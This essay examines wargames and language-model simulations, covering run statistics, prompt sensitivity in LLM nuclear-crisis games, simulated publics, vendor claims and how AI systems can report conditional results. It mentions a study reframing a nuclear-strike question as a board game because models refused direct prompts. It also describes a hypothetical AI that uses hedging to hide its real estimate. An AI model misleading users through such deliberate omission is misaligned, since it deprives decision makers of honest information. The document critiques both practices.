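John Curry has spent years collecting and publishing professional wargames. In *Professional wargaming* (Curry, 2020), he examined a sample of declassified games, from British War Office rules of 1896 to recent games about Ukraine, and found significant errors. He concludes that people are too confident in games' power to predict and that current games probably have similar flaws, but he still considers them invaluable for training and planning.

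Curry's study is a good reason to distrust a single game, but it doesn't give an error rate for games in general or show that planners would have done better without them. A game can also be wrong about the weapons and still teach officers to coordinate, or predict the right winner for the wrong reasons.

The 2023 Ukrainian counteroffensive shows how hard it is to judge a game afterwards. American officers tested the plans in eight tabletop games. Halstead's *Plans, Pedagogy, and Paper Wars* recounts a *Washington Post* report that Ukrainian officials later thought the games had failed because "it doesn't work like that now". Some wargamers replied that the officials had ignored the context of the games. To settle the argument, one would have to know what the games assumed about drones, minefields and the supply of weapons, and whether the army then carried out the plan that had been tested.

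### What a report of a game should state

Bartels recommends that reports explain a game's design and limits as well as its findings, because the reports reach people who did not attend the game. The CSIS game shows what such a report would need to include.

| What to state | In the CSIS game |
|---|---|
| Who played | Outside players, some with experience of Pacific operations, helped by project staff |
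| How often | 24 times, including three plays of the base scenario |
| What was fixed | China invades, Taiwan resists, and players make no political or nuclear decisions |
| What varied | When the United States joins, Japan's role, how well weapons work, and the skill of the forces |
| What would change the conclusion | Taiwan surrenders, the United States stays out, or it can't use its bases in Japan |

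The last row is the most useful for a decision maker, and a report can also list which findings held when the assumptions changed. In the CSIS game, the United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and 10 to 20 other large warships. That finding deserves more trust than the result of any single play, although every play used much the same combat rules.

Authors should also report any changes to the rules. The CSIS report's summary says the same rules applied to every play, but a later chapter mentions slight changes in response to players' feedback. The changes may not have mattered, but a reader comparing an early play with a late one needs to know about them.

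As with a stress test, the main conditions belong in the same sentence as the result. A summary of this game could read: "If China invades and Taiwan resists, and the United States quickly joins the fight from bases in Japan, the invasion will probably fail, with heavy losses on all sides." It could then add that the game did not examine whether China will invade.

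## What repeated runs by AI models show

CSIS played its Taiwan game 24 times. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine language models decide more than 3,000 times whether a country should launch a nuclear weapon. Each decision took a single request to a model and required no human players or umpires. Such easy repetition fixes a weakness of human wargames, in which one unusual game can look typical. It also produces precise percentages, which readers can easily mistake for measurements of the real world.

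The models also produced about 780,000 words of reasoning across Payne's 21 simulated nuclear crises. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) argues that researchers need evidence beyond plausible behaviour that their simulated people match real ones.

It can be hard to find anyone to question about the result, because neither the designer who wrote the prompt nor the company that trained the model can fully explain why the model picked one action over another.

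### What a share of runs measures

Suppose the port city's modellers have a language model play the wholesalers, shopkeepers and officials. They run the simulation 1,000 times, and prices rise by more than 5% in 800 of the runs. Another 1,000 runs would give a slightly different count by chance. The standard error measures how much the share tends to vary:

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 80%, from 77.5% to 82.5%. If the share stayed at 80% over 10,000 runs, the interval would narrow to 79.2–80.8%.

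This interval estimates the share of runs in which prices would rise if the modellers ran the same program forever. The program includes the language model, its settings, every word of the prompt and the rules that turn choices into prices. A colleague then rewrites the prompt, keeping every fact but describing the shopkeepers in a paragraph instead of a table. Another 1,000 runs give 55%, with an interval of 51.9% to 58.1%. Both intervals can be correct because they describe different programs, but neither estimates how often prices rise when real ports close.

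The total error has two parts:

run share − real probability = (run share − program's long-run share) + (program's long-run share − real probability)

Running the simulation four times as often halves the sampling error, but model error stays the same however many runs there are. Running one model 1,000 times is more like asking one economist the same question 1,000 times than like asking 1,000 economists. If prices really had a 40% chance of rising during a closure, the first version of the program would overestimate that chance by about 40 points, whether it was run 1,000 times or a million.

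The modellers could average their two results and report 67.5%, but they didn't draw the two prompts at random from the ways a real closure might go, so they have no particular reason to trust the average. Because the results are 25 points apart, at least one of them must be wrong by 12.5 points or more, whatever the real probability is. That is far more than the margin of error in either interval.

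### How far a prompt can move the result

Researchers have found much larger changes than the one from 80% to 55%. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The researchers presented the same description of a strategic, payoff-maximising player as plain prose, a bulleted list or a table. With GPT-5.2, the format alone changed how often the player cooperated by up to 76 percentage points. With another model, the same change in format shifted the rate by 1 point, so a builder can't assume that a prompt that worked with one model is safe to use with another.

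Touchent's experiment changed the language. Two fictional countries compete for a resource, and only one has nuclear weapons. After nine rounds that Touchent wrote in advance, the model chooses the armed country's last move. Launching always wins the game and carries no risk of retaliation. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 30 runs of each version.

| Position of the armed country | English prompt | Japanese prompt |
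|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 97% | 90% |
| Level | 93% | 17% |
| Winning easily | 40% | 0% |

The difference between English and Japanese in the middle row is too large to be chance. Even with only 30 runs, the 95% intervals are roughly 79% to 98% for English and 7% to 34% for Japanese. A smaller change also had a large effect. When the country was winning easily, adding "reason in English" to the English prompt raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, though most people would expect that instruction to change nothing.

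GPT-5.2, on the other hand, launched in at least 93% of runs in every position and language. This consistency is good evidence of how GPT-5.2 plays Touchent's game, but a poor guide to how governments would act, since nuclear powers have accepted defeat in wars against countries without nuclear weapons. A person playing the game might also launch, because the prompt described a board game and never mentioned civilians. It was written that way partly because some models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

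### Early wargames with language models

In July 2023 Bloomberg reported that the US Department of Defense was testing five language models on military planning in a simulated conflict. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites this report as a reason to study how such models behave.

In each game of the simulation, one language model played all eight countries for 14 imagined days. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack, and another language model described the consequences. Some games began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others peacefully. All five models tested showed some escalation, often through arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The researchers advise reading these results in the context of their method, not as strong evidence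 about AI decision-makers in general.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how people and AI models played the same wargame. In the game, 48 teams made up of 214 national security experts advised a US president on a confrontation with Chinese boats near Taiwan. Partway through the game, an AI weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Three OpenAI models then played it, with a single model simulating the discussion among each team's six members. Each setup produced 80 games.

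GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9. A "match" meant only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, which is more likely with a sample as small as 48 human teams. The counts also don't show which actions differed. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to let the AI weapon choose targets automatically.

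The simulated teams were also much less varied than real ones. Their members agreed with each other in what the researchers call "farcical harmony", and describing them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their choices. If the characters assigned to simulated players barely affect their choices, many runs with different characters will understate how much real teams vary.

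These models are now old, and newer ones may play very differently. The studies are still useful for their designs, especially Lamparth and colleagues', because few later wargames with language models have had as large a human comparison group.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in two-player games. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Payne reports that players used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning smaller ones aimed at military targets, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one player escalated to threatening an all-out nuclear attack.

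The rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A threat to destroy cities had its full effect on territory only once either side had used a nuclear weapon. The models didn't see the numbers behind the actions, but they saw what they had gained or lost each turn.

Some of the prompts also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, players were told that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate" and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they were warned that backing down would cause allies to defect. This may help explain why no model ever chose any of the eight options for concession, a result Payne finds puzzling.

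The choice of model also mattered, not just the rules and prompts. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the scenario about allies, neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons in 40 turns.

The 95% figure comes from 20 of 21 games. If the games were a random sample of all the games Payne could have run, the 95% confidence interval would be about 77% to 99%. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions about every finding.

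Payne's counting method may also have raised the figure. He gave each action a number and counted anything from 450 upwards as tactical nuclear use. But the actions at 850 and 950 are threats, so a player who jumped straight to one would have counted as using a nuclear weapon without firing one. Payne mentions three times when a player made such a threat before anyone had crossed the nuclear threshold. Someone may have used a weapon later in those games, so the true share could be 95% or somewhat less.

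Payne's statement that a taboo against nuclear weapons did not stop "our models" from escalating fits the evidence. He also makes a stronger claim, that the tournament challenges scholars who think a deep norm has restrained human leaders since 1945. The tournament can't support that claim until someone has done the calibration against human reasoning that Payne himself calls for.

### How headlines reported the 95%

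King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), contains two findings with the same percentage, which a hurried reporter could easily confuse. Both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, in 95% of games. The release also quotes Payne as saying that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games.

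News outlets mostly reported the more dramatic finding. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) presented the models' choices as a general preference. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* gave the count, 20 of 21 games, which is more informative than the percentage alone. It also said the models "launched strategic strikes three times", but in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, which the game's random accidents escalated to all-out nuclear war.

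Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* applied the result to AI wargames in general. That generalization is wrong because nuclear use was rare in Rivera and colleagues' games. With Touchent's English prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of runs when it was losing badly and never otherwise.

All of these headlines made clear that the wars were simulated, so they didn't present the result as a forecast of a real war. A reader could still conclude that an AI system advising a real government would recommend nuclear weapons 95% of the time. Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but he also said that people already use such models to inform strategists' decisions. A model's behavior in that job would depend on its instructions, which probably wouldn't include Payne's scoring rules.

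Leo Keay, who also simulates nuclear crises with language models, describes his results more cautiously in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI. He runs each scenario hundreds of times under varying conditions to get "distributions of possible outcomes". He writes that his goal is exploration, not prediction, but that policymakers often ask for a forecast anyway. The word "distributions" may encourage them, because it normally refers to probabilities.

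Keay found that countries in his simulations tended to use nuclear weapons first when they were about to lose a conventional war, well before their survival was at stake. He is somewhat reassured that he reached similar conclusions in exercises with human players. But he had also given the model lessons from wargames, so the agreement may partly reflect those lessons.

### Simulated publics

Simulations of public opinion are easier to check than simulations of nuclear war, because researchers can ask real people the same questions. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known test. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered them again two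 weeks later. The researchers then had a language model imitate each person, using the interview but not the answers it had to predict.

People often cite the study's figure of 85%. As Das and colleagues explain, it means that the simulated people matched the participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own two weeks later, not that the simulated people gave the right answer 85% of the time. This adjustment is a fair way to allow for people who change their minds, but it raises every method's score, including those of very simple methods. Park and colleagues have since revised the study using a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The last column below applies the same calculation to their new results.

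| Method of prediction | Answers predicted correctly | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Give everyone the most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Language model with age, gender and similar facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Language model with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Decision trees with demographics and other survey answers | 72.6% | 91% |
| Language model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
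| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

With only demographic facts, which many simulated publics rely on, the language model did barely better than predicting the same answer for everyone. The interviews helped a lot, and with other survey answers added, the model did about as well as decision trees, an older statistical method. The trees had the advantage of being trained on other participants' answers to the question they were predicting. The language model didn't need those answers, so it could be more useful for a question that nobody has asked before.

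Predicting individuals well doesn't guarantee accurate totals. Simulated people built from demographic facts tend to be too similar to each other, to hold opinions that are too consistent, and to react too strongly in experiments. Adding the interviews and surveys removed roughly half of each distortion. Even with that data, a city simulating its residents' response to a new bus fare could overestimate how many would change their plans.

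The extra information also didn't help the model predict choices about real money. Participants played economic games in which they decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger. The model's average error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with interviews and surveys, compared with 0.21 for the participants' own second attempt. Simulated people's choices were closer than real people's to the ones that would earn them the most. A model that has done well at predicting what people say may therefore not do as well at predicting what they do.

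### The dispute over validation

Agent-based models, which simulate a society by simulating its members, are much older than language models. Critics have long complained that modelers could adjust them to fit almost any data. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed agent-based models that use language models and found that many studies checked only whether the simulated people seemed believable. They expect language models to make validation harder, because nobody can trace why a model gave a particular answer, and the answer may reflect stereotypes of the group being simulated. A model might also reproduce an event from its training data, so that a simulation of a past election appears to predict a result that was already in that data.

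Anthis, Liu and colleagues are more hopeful in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025). They cite a test on 70 experiments with representative samples of Americans, in which GPT-4 predicted most of the variation in the average effects, after an adjustment for measurement error. This is strong evidence that a model can predict which messages or treatments will work better. It is weaker evidence that a model can predict how well each will work, because a model that doubled the size of every effect would still rank them correctly.

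Anthis and colleagues also describe failures. In one game, a player asks for between 11 and 20 points and gets a 20-point bonus if the request is exactly one less than the opponent's. People's choices vary widely, with a median of 17, while language models almost always choose 19 or 20. The researchers think better prompts and training can overcome such problems, but for now they recommend simulations for pilot studies and exploration, where finding an interesting possibility matters more than avoiding a false one.

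The two sides disagree mainly about how much simulations can improve. Park and colleagues' results support the hopeful view for survey answers, where detailed information brought large gains, but the economic games support the sceptics. Neither side's evidence justifies treating an untested simulation as a forecast.

Ye and colleagues propose that the checks a simulation needs should depend on the claim it is used to support. Someone who uses a simulation to suggest a hypothesis needs only to show that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, model or random seed. A claim about why something happens needs more checks, and a claim about what a policy would do needs the most, partly because readers may take the simulated effect for a reliable prediction. These checks are a sensible minimum, but a simulation can pass them all and still be wrong, as GPT-5.2's steady launch rate suggests.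 An author therefore also needs to compare the simulation with real outcomes.

### How companies describe their simulations

Companies now sell simulated populations, and often describe them sometimes as simulations and sometimes as predictions. Aaru, a start-up founded in 2024, assigns thousands of AI agents an age, an income, a postal code and other traits, and surveys them in place of people. Aaru's *How a simulation works* summarises the process as "Set the conditions. Simulate what comes after.", which is a good description of a scenario. On its home page, however, Aaru says it uses measurable outcomes "to become more accurate than any survey or traditional research", which is a claim to predict what people really do.

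Joon Sung Park, who led the interview study, now runs a company called Simile. Simile's *The Simulation Company* first offers customers a way "to preview the effect before triggering the cause", then says the company is developing a model that "predicts human behavior in any situation". The published evidence doesn't yet support that ambition, since Park and colleagues' paper reports that rich personal information didn't improve predictions of choices in economic games.

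Jonne Kamphorst, another author of the study, is chief scientific officer of Prior Foundry, which wants to improve how governments and corporations make decisions. In a profile published by the start-up programme a16z Speedrun, Kamphorst says, "We give decision-makers a crystal ball," which he describes as the ability to simulate outcomes and stress-test choices. Keay, by contrast, writes that leaders are unlikely to get a crystal ball from AI. Y Combinator's *Artificial Societies* is more restrained. It describes a company that offers to simulate how investors, policy influencers and other audiences react to a message, so that large businesses can test their communications.

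Ned Koh, one of Aaru's founders, told Fortune (2026) that the company sells to businesses by telling them, "Do not trust our model." According to Fortune, Aaru trains and tests its system on outcomes such as election results and purchases. These are the right things to test against if the buyer can see the scores and the model had no access to the results beforehand.

Aaru's home page describes a home goods company that used a simulation to choose between two designs for an appliance, then "shipped a simpler design with greater confidence and less development effort". The company apparently treated the simulation as a forecast of what its customers would want. Aaru doesn't name the company or report how the appliance sold, so readers can't tell whether the added confidence was justified.

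### When a simulation can serve as a forecast

A simulation's author can fairly call its result a forecast after testing the method on outcomes the model had no access to. Events after the model's training are the safest choice, provided the model can't look them up, but unpublished results also work. Park and colleagues' survey test met this standard for individuals, because the participants' answers to the target questions were private. The team's tests on published experiments are weaker evidence, because the results may have been in the model's training data. Recording predictions in advance, as Imam did for the metro closure, also stops the author from adjusting the prompt until it gives the right answer.

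The next step is to score the predictions. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

A score means little without a simple method to compare it with. Suppose the port's modellers find 50 closures at other ports that are absent from the language model's training data, and prices rose by more than 5% in 30 of them. Giving a 60% chance of such a rise every time would score 0.24 on average. A simulation that produced such a rise in 80% of runs for every closure would score 0.28, which is worse, so the city would do better to use the 60% figure.

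Now suppose the simulation gave 80% for half of the closures and 40% for the rest, and prices rose in 20 of the first 25 and 10 of the second 25. Its average score would be 0.20. This simulation beats the simple method because it can tell the more dangerous closures from the less dangerous ones. (The 60% comes from the same 50 cases, which slightly flatters the simple method. In practice the modellers should take it from earlier closures.)

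Testing can also make an inaccurate share of runs useful. If prices actually rose in only 60% of the cases where 80% of runs showed a rise, the modellers can report 60% the next time 80% of runs show one, as long as they have enough cases to trust the correction. They would need to test again after changing the language model or the prompt, because the earlier test covered only the old version.

Even then, the result would forecast only what happens if the port closes. Good scores on port closures would also be weak evidence of how accurately the same simulation predicts the effects of an airport strike. The more a new case differs from the tested cases, the less the test supports using the simulation as a forecast.

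Some simulations can't pass such a test because there are no real outcomes to score them against. No two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war, so nobody can check whether Payne's 95% or Keay's distributions are close to the truth. Researchers could test whether language models predict smaller decisions, such as how governments respond to sanctions or border clashes. Success there would be encouraging, but those decisions are very different from the one that matters most, whether to use nuclear weapons. Until researchers can show that success on smaller decisions carries over to that one, these simulations are better used to find possibilities that experts have overlooked and can then check by other means.

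## How an AI system should present a simulation

An AI system that runs a simulation usually writes the report on it too, so its developer can set rules in advance for how it words the results. Suppose the port city's councillor asks such a system what a three-month closure would do to prices, and it replies:

> Local prices will rise sharply when the port closes. There is an 80% chance of an increase above 5%. Supermarket shelves will be empty by the second week, with long queues outside. The city should start stockpiling now.

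"When" and "will" make the assumption sound like an expectation, and the 80% is stated without its condition. The councillor can't tell whether the shelves emptied in every run or in only one. The last sentence recommends spending money but doesn't address whether the port will close.

The easiest repair, adding "This is a simulation, not a forecast" at the end, isn't enough. The rest of the reply still reads as a prediction of a closure, so the councillor has to choose which part to believe. Even if she believes the disclaimer, she still doesn't know what the 80% means or how likely a closure is.

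### Seven steps

1. Find out whether the user wants a forecast or a what-if, and for which decision. If the councillor is choosing between standby trucks and a second cold store, she needs to know whether the chance of a closure is above 25%. If she is planning an emergency drill, she may not need a probability at all. A question costs her time, so the system can often state its guess instead. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wanted its models to behave, includes the example of a user who asks about colleges in Rochester without naming the state. The recommended answer assumes New York and invites a correction. The port system could write, "I've treated this as a what-if for planning. Tell me if you also want the chance of a closure."

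2. State the condition and who chose it. If the councillor asked about "a long closure" and the system settled on three months, she needs to know, because she may have had six weeks in mind. If the port's insurer chose the scenario, that may be evidence about the risk. This step takes only a clause, though a sponsor may not want readers to know that it set the terms.

3. Put the condition in the same sentence as every headline result. People who quote a report copy sentences, and they rarely copy the paragraph around them. "If the port closes for three months, prices will probably rise by more than 5%" is longer and duller than "Prices will probably rise", but it is much harder to misquote. The condition should come first, so that it survives if somebody cuts the sentence short.

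4. Say what a share of runs means. "800 of 1,000 runs" describes a program. The system should also report how much the count changes with a different prompt, and how well the program has matched real cases if anyone has checked. This is probably the most expensive step, since it means running the simulation again and looking for real closures to compare it with. It can also make the result look weaker, as it should if a new prompt changes the count a lot.

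5. Give a separate forecast of the condition, or say that there isn't one. The forecast needs a source, a date and its own sentence. The risk is that a language model's guess can look as solid as an insurer's estimate. But if the only percentage in the reply is the 80%, the councillor will probably use that.

6. Name the omissions that could reverse the result. Every simulation leaves out almost everything, so a full list would be useless. The port simulation might ignore both the weather and the refrigerated space at neighbouring ports, but perhaps only the second could turn a large price rise into a small one. Finding such omissions usually takes somebody who knows the port. Mentioning a possibility can also make it seem more likely, as Tversky and Kahneman found, so the system should add whether anyone has checked it.

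7. Repeat the condition in summaries, tables, slides and later turns of the conversation. A column headed "Price rise if port closes for three months" still makes sense when somebody pastes the table into another document. Long conversations need reminders too. OpenAI noted in 2025 that ChatGPT may drop parts of a very long conversation without the user realising. The model could then lose sight of the condition while the councillor keeps asking about the 80%. Repetition is tedious, but after the first mention a short form such as "if closed" is enough.

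### The reply rewritten

Suppose the system has also found 50 past closures at other ports, and prices rose by more than 5% in 30 of them. Its reply could be:

> If the port closes for three months, local prices will probably rise by more than 5%, as they did in 30 of 50 past closures at other ports. The main danger here is that the region's only large cold store is inside the port, so trucked food would have nowhere to go. You chose the three-month closure, and simulating it doesn't show how likely it is. The port's insurer puts the chance at 10% for next year. When I simulated the closure, prices rose by more than 5% in 800 of 1,000 runs, but in 550 when I worded the same facts differently. These are counts of simulated runs, not real closures. The simulation leaves out refrigerated space at neighbouring ports. If they have plenty, prices may hardly rise, so I'd check this before you pay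 for trucks or a second cold store.

The new reply is about 150 words, nearly four times as long as the first. A councillor who reads only the first sentence still sees the condition. The cold store replaces the queues and empty shelves because she can check whether it is really inside the port.

She may then ask, "So how likely is it?" This could refer to the closure, to a price rise if the port closes, or to a price rise from any cause. A system that replies that simulations can't predict the future has avoided a reasonable question, and she will probably go back to the 80%. A better answer is:

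> If you mean the chance that prices rise by more than 5% for any reason, I estimate about 10% to 13% for next year. This combines the insurer's 10% chance of a closure with a 55% to 80% chance of the price rise if the port closes, and a rough guess of 5% if it doesn't. If the dockers' wage talks broke down and the chance of a closure doubled, my estimate would be 15% to 20%.

The low end is 0.55 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90, or 10%, and using 0.80 instead of 0.55 gives 12.5%. The two prompts gave estimates 25 points apart for what happens in a closure, but this changes the overall probability by only 2.5 points, because a closure is unlikely. The councillor can also see from the answer which number to question if she disagrees.

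### How qualifications disappear in retelling

Other people will shorten even a careful reply. The councillor's assistant summarises it for a briefing, a colleague turns the briefing into a slide, and a reporter writes a headline from the slide. If each of them keeps the condition 70% of the time, the chance that it reaches the headline is 0.7³, or about 34%. If putting the condition in the same sentence as the result raised each rate to 90%, the chance would be about 73%. These rates are invented to illustrate how losses compound over several summaries.

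The assistant may well use a language model to write the briefing. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries broadened claims by turning results about particular people into general statements, changing the past tense to the present, or turning descriptions into advice. In the port example, "prices rose in 800 of 1,000 runs" could become "port closures raise prices", and then "the city should stockpile food".

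One original abstract reported that a diabetes drug, at either of two weekly doses, controlled young people's blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. The version written by the model LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease, and left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo.

Some of the models received two prompts, one that only asked for a summary and one that also told them not to introduce inaccuracies. The table shows how many of their summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained at least one of these broad claims. Only 20 of the original abstracts did.

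| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

The warning made the summaries worse for three of these four models. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant tends to make them think of one, but they did not test this. Lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's output is, worked much better. The odds of a broad claim were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7.

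Expert summaries in a medical digest, *NEJM Journal Watch*, were not significantly more likely than the original articles to contain broad claims. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in summaries of the same articles by several OpenAI models and DeepSeek as in the expert summaries. But these experts were writing for other experts, and a reporter in a hurry might do no better than the models.

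The study did not count how often summaries dropped conditions, so it is only indirect evidence about scenarios. "If the port closes, prices rise" would count as a broad claim because it is general and in the present tense, even though it keeps its condition. The models date from early 2025 or before, and today's may behave differently. A developer can check by giving the current model conditional results to summarise and counting how many conditions the summaries keep.

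Because the general warning worked so badly, it makes sense to tell a model what to write instead of what to avoid. For example, a developer could instruct it to begin every result with "if the port closes for three months". Peters and Chin-Yee propose that developers have models report findings in the past tense, though they haven't tested this. A developer can also have an ordinary program flag any sentence that contains the 80% figure but not the condition.

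### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

In October 2025, OpenAI told its models to mention uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does. By default, they were to express it in everyday phrases such as "I think" and avoid percentages unless the user or developer asked for them. This is reasonable for most conversations but works badly for simulations, which produce percentages anyway. The councillor could get a vague "probably not" in answer to her question, alongside an exact 80% that answers a different one.

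OpenAI also ranked a confident right answer best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong one. A conditional result is hard to place in this ranking. "80%" may be right if the port closes but badly wrong as a forecast for next year, so a confident "80%" could be the best answer or the worst, depending on which question the councillor thinks she asked.

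OpenAI replaced this version in October 2026, announcing the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company wants its models to be truthful about their uncertainty and has retired much of its detailed style guidance. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that a model should distinguish what a user said from what the model inferred, and that in unclear or sensitive cases it should disclose an assumption or ask about it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

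The company still warns that its models don't fully follow the document, as KIberblick notes, so a developer who wants percentages and conditions should ask for them explicitly and check that they appear.

Role-play raises a different problem, because a model playing a character writes things that aren't true. In an example from the 2025 version, a user asks for made-up government statistics for a satirical article. OpenAI approved of inventing them, since the user doesn't expect the truth. The sample answer presents an invented unemployment rate as official and labels its figures fictional only in a separate sentence. Anyone who copied the statistic would probably not copy that sentence with it.

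*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models. According to Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic uses the term "performative assertions" for statements made while, for example, playing a character or arguing as devil's advocate. A simulation report can mix these with sincere claims. A simulated shopkeeper's complaint is performative, but "Prices rose in 800 of 1,000 runs" is a sincere claim about a program, and "the city should stockpile" is a sincere recommendation about the real world. A model can follow the rules for each kind of statement and still mislead a reader who can't tell them apart.

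Confusing a simulation with reality can also affect what an AI system does. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the new Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even in an apparent simulation, unless instructed otherwise. Without this instruction, a system that is playing the harbour master and has access to email could tell real shipping companies that the port has closed.

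### Standards for human analysts

US intelligence analysts have worked under written rules about uncertainty for years. After the September 11 attacks and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons, Congress required checks on whether analysts properly expressed uncertainty in their reports, according to the National Intelligence University. The current rules are in ICD 203, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies.

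ODNI's directive *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysts to state any assumption that an argument depends on and explain what follows if the assumption is wrong. They should also name signs that would change their judgment, as the answer about the dockers' wage talks does. Charts and tables have to meet the same standards as the text.

The directive also ties words to probabilities. "Very unlikely" means 5% to 20%, "unlikely" means 20% to 45%, "roughly even chance" means 45% to 55%, and "likely" or "probable" means 55% to 80%. By these definitions, the rewritten reply's "probably" fits all the evidence about a closure, which ranged from 55% to 80%, but the overall chance of a price rise is "very unlikely". A reader who forgets the condition therefore takes a "very unlikely" outcome to be "likely", three steps up the scale. Since few councillors know these definitions, the system should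 give the numbers too.

ODNI's directive doesn't let analysts state an event's likelihood and their confidence in the judgment in the same sentence, because readers could easily confuse the two. There is a similar case for stating the chance of a closure and its effects in separate sentences. But the National Intelligence University reports that analysts struggled to apply the directive's requirements on confidence because it did not define the levels, so agencies used them inconsistently. A developer who tells a model to "state your confidence" without defining the levels can expect the same problem.

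The British government's guidance, *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), is more general and covers how officials should produce good analysis. In *How we wrote the AQuA Book* (Government Actuary's Department, 2025), an actuary who worked on it mentions its aim of transparency about assumptions and uncertainty. *Strategy and Analysis Opperational Guidance* (Environmental Standards Scotland, 2025) explains the earlier edition's principle that analysts must check both that an analysis is free of errors and that it suits its purpose. The port simulation could be free of errors but unsuitable if the city used it to estimate the chance of a price rise next year.

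### Objections

Readers may skip a report that has too many caveats, so it helps to keep the list of omissions short. It helps more to state the condition as part of the result, so that anyone who reads the result also reads the condition. Experiments on financial warnings suggest that extra warnings can be useless or even harmful. ODNI tells analysts to avoid boilerplate when they explain how their judgments have changed, and this is sensible advice for caveats too. The system can usually cut any sentence that could appear unchanged in any simulation report.

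Vivid stories are also useful in training. Hospital managers who rehearse a port closure should feel some pressure, and a reminder in every paragraph that the scenario is hypothetical would ruin the exercise. The system can state the scenario's condition before and after the story without interrupting it. But anything that could be shared outside the exercise needs its own label, which is why organisers of emergency drills often begin each message with the word "exercise". The invented headlines in the Citrini essay had no such labels.

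The more serious objection is that a system can use hedging to hide its estimate. Suppose it has read that the wage talks are collapsing and would put the chance of a closure at 60%. If it presents the closure only as a what-if and offers no forecast, every sentence may be true, but the councillor will be badly misled. OpenAI's 2025 rules treated such deliberate omission as lying, and ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. A system should therefore say it has no forecast only when it has no useful basis for one. If it has relevant evidence but low confidence in its number, it should report the evidence.

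Giving an estimate is also risky, because the councillor may trust it more than it deserves. The system can reduce this risk by saying how accurate its earlier estimates were, or that nobody has scored them.

### Tested advice and reasonable advice

No experiment cited here tested the seven steps together, and the evidence for individual steps is uneven.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Ask what the user wants | Reasonable, but untested |
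| State the condition and who chose it | Reasonable, but experts still adjusted their advice to scenarios assigned at random |
| Put the condition in the same sentence | Reasonable, but untested |
| Explain the share of runs | Warnings against a specific mistake helped investors somewhat |
| Give a separate forecast | Probabilities helped a small minority understand investment scenarios |
| Name important omissions | Reasonable, and ODNI requires something similar for key assumptions |
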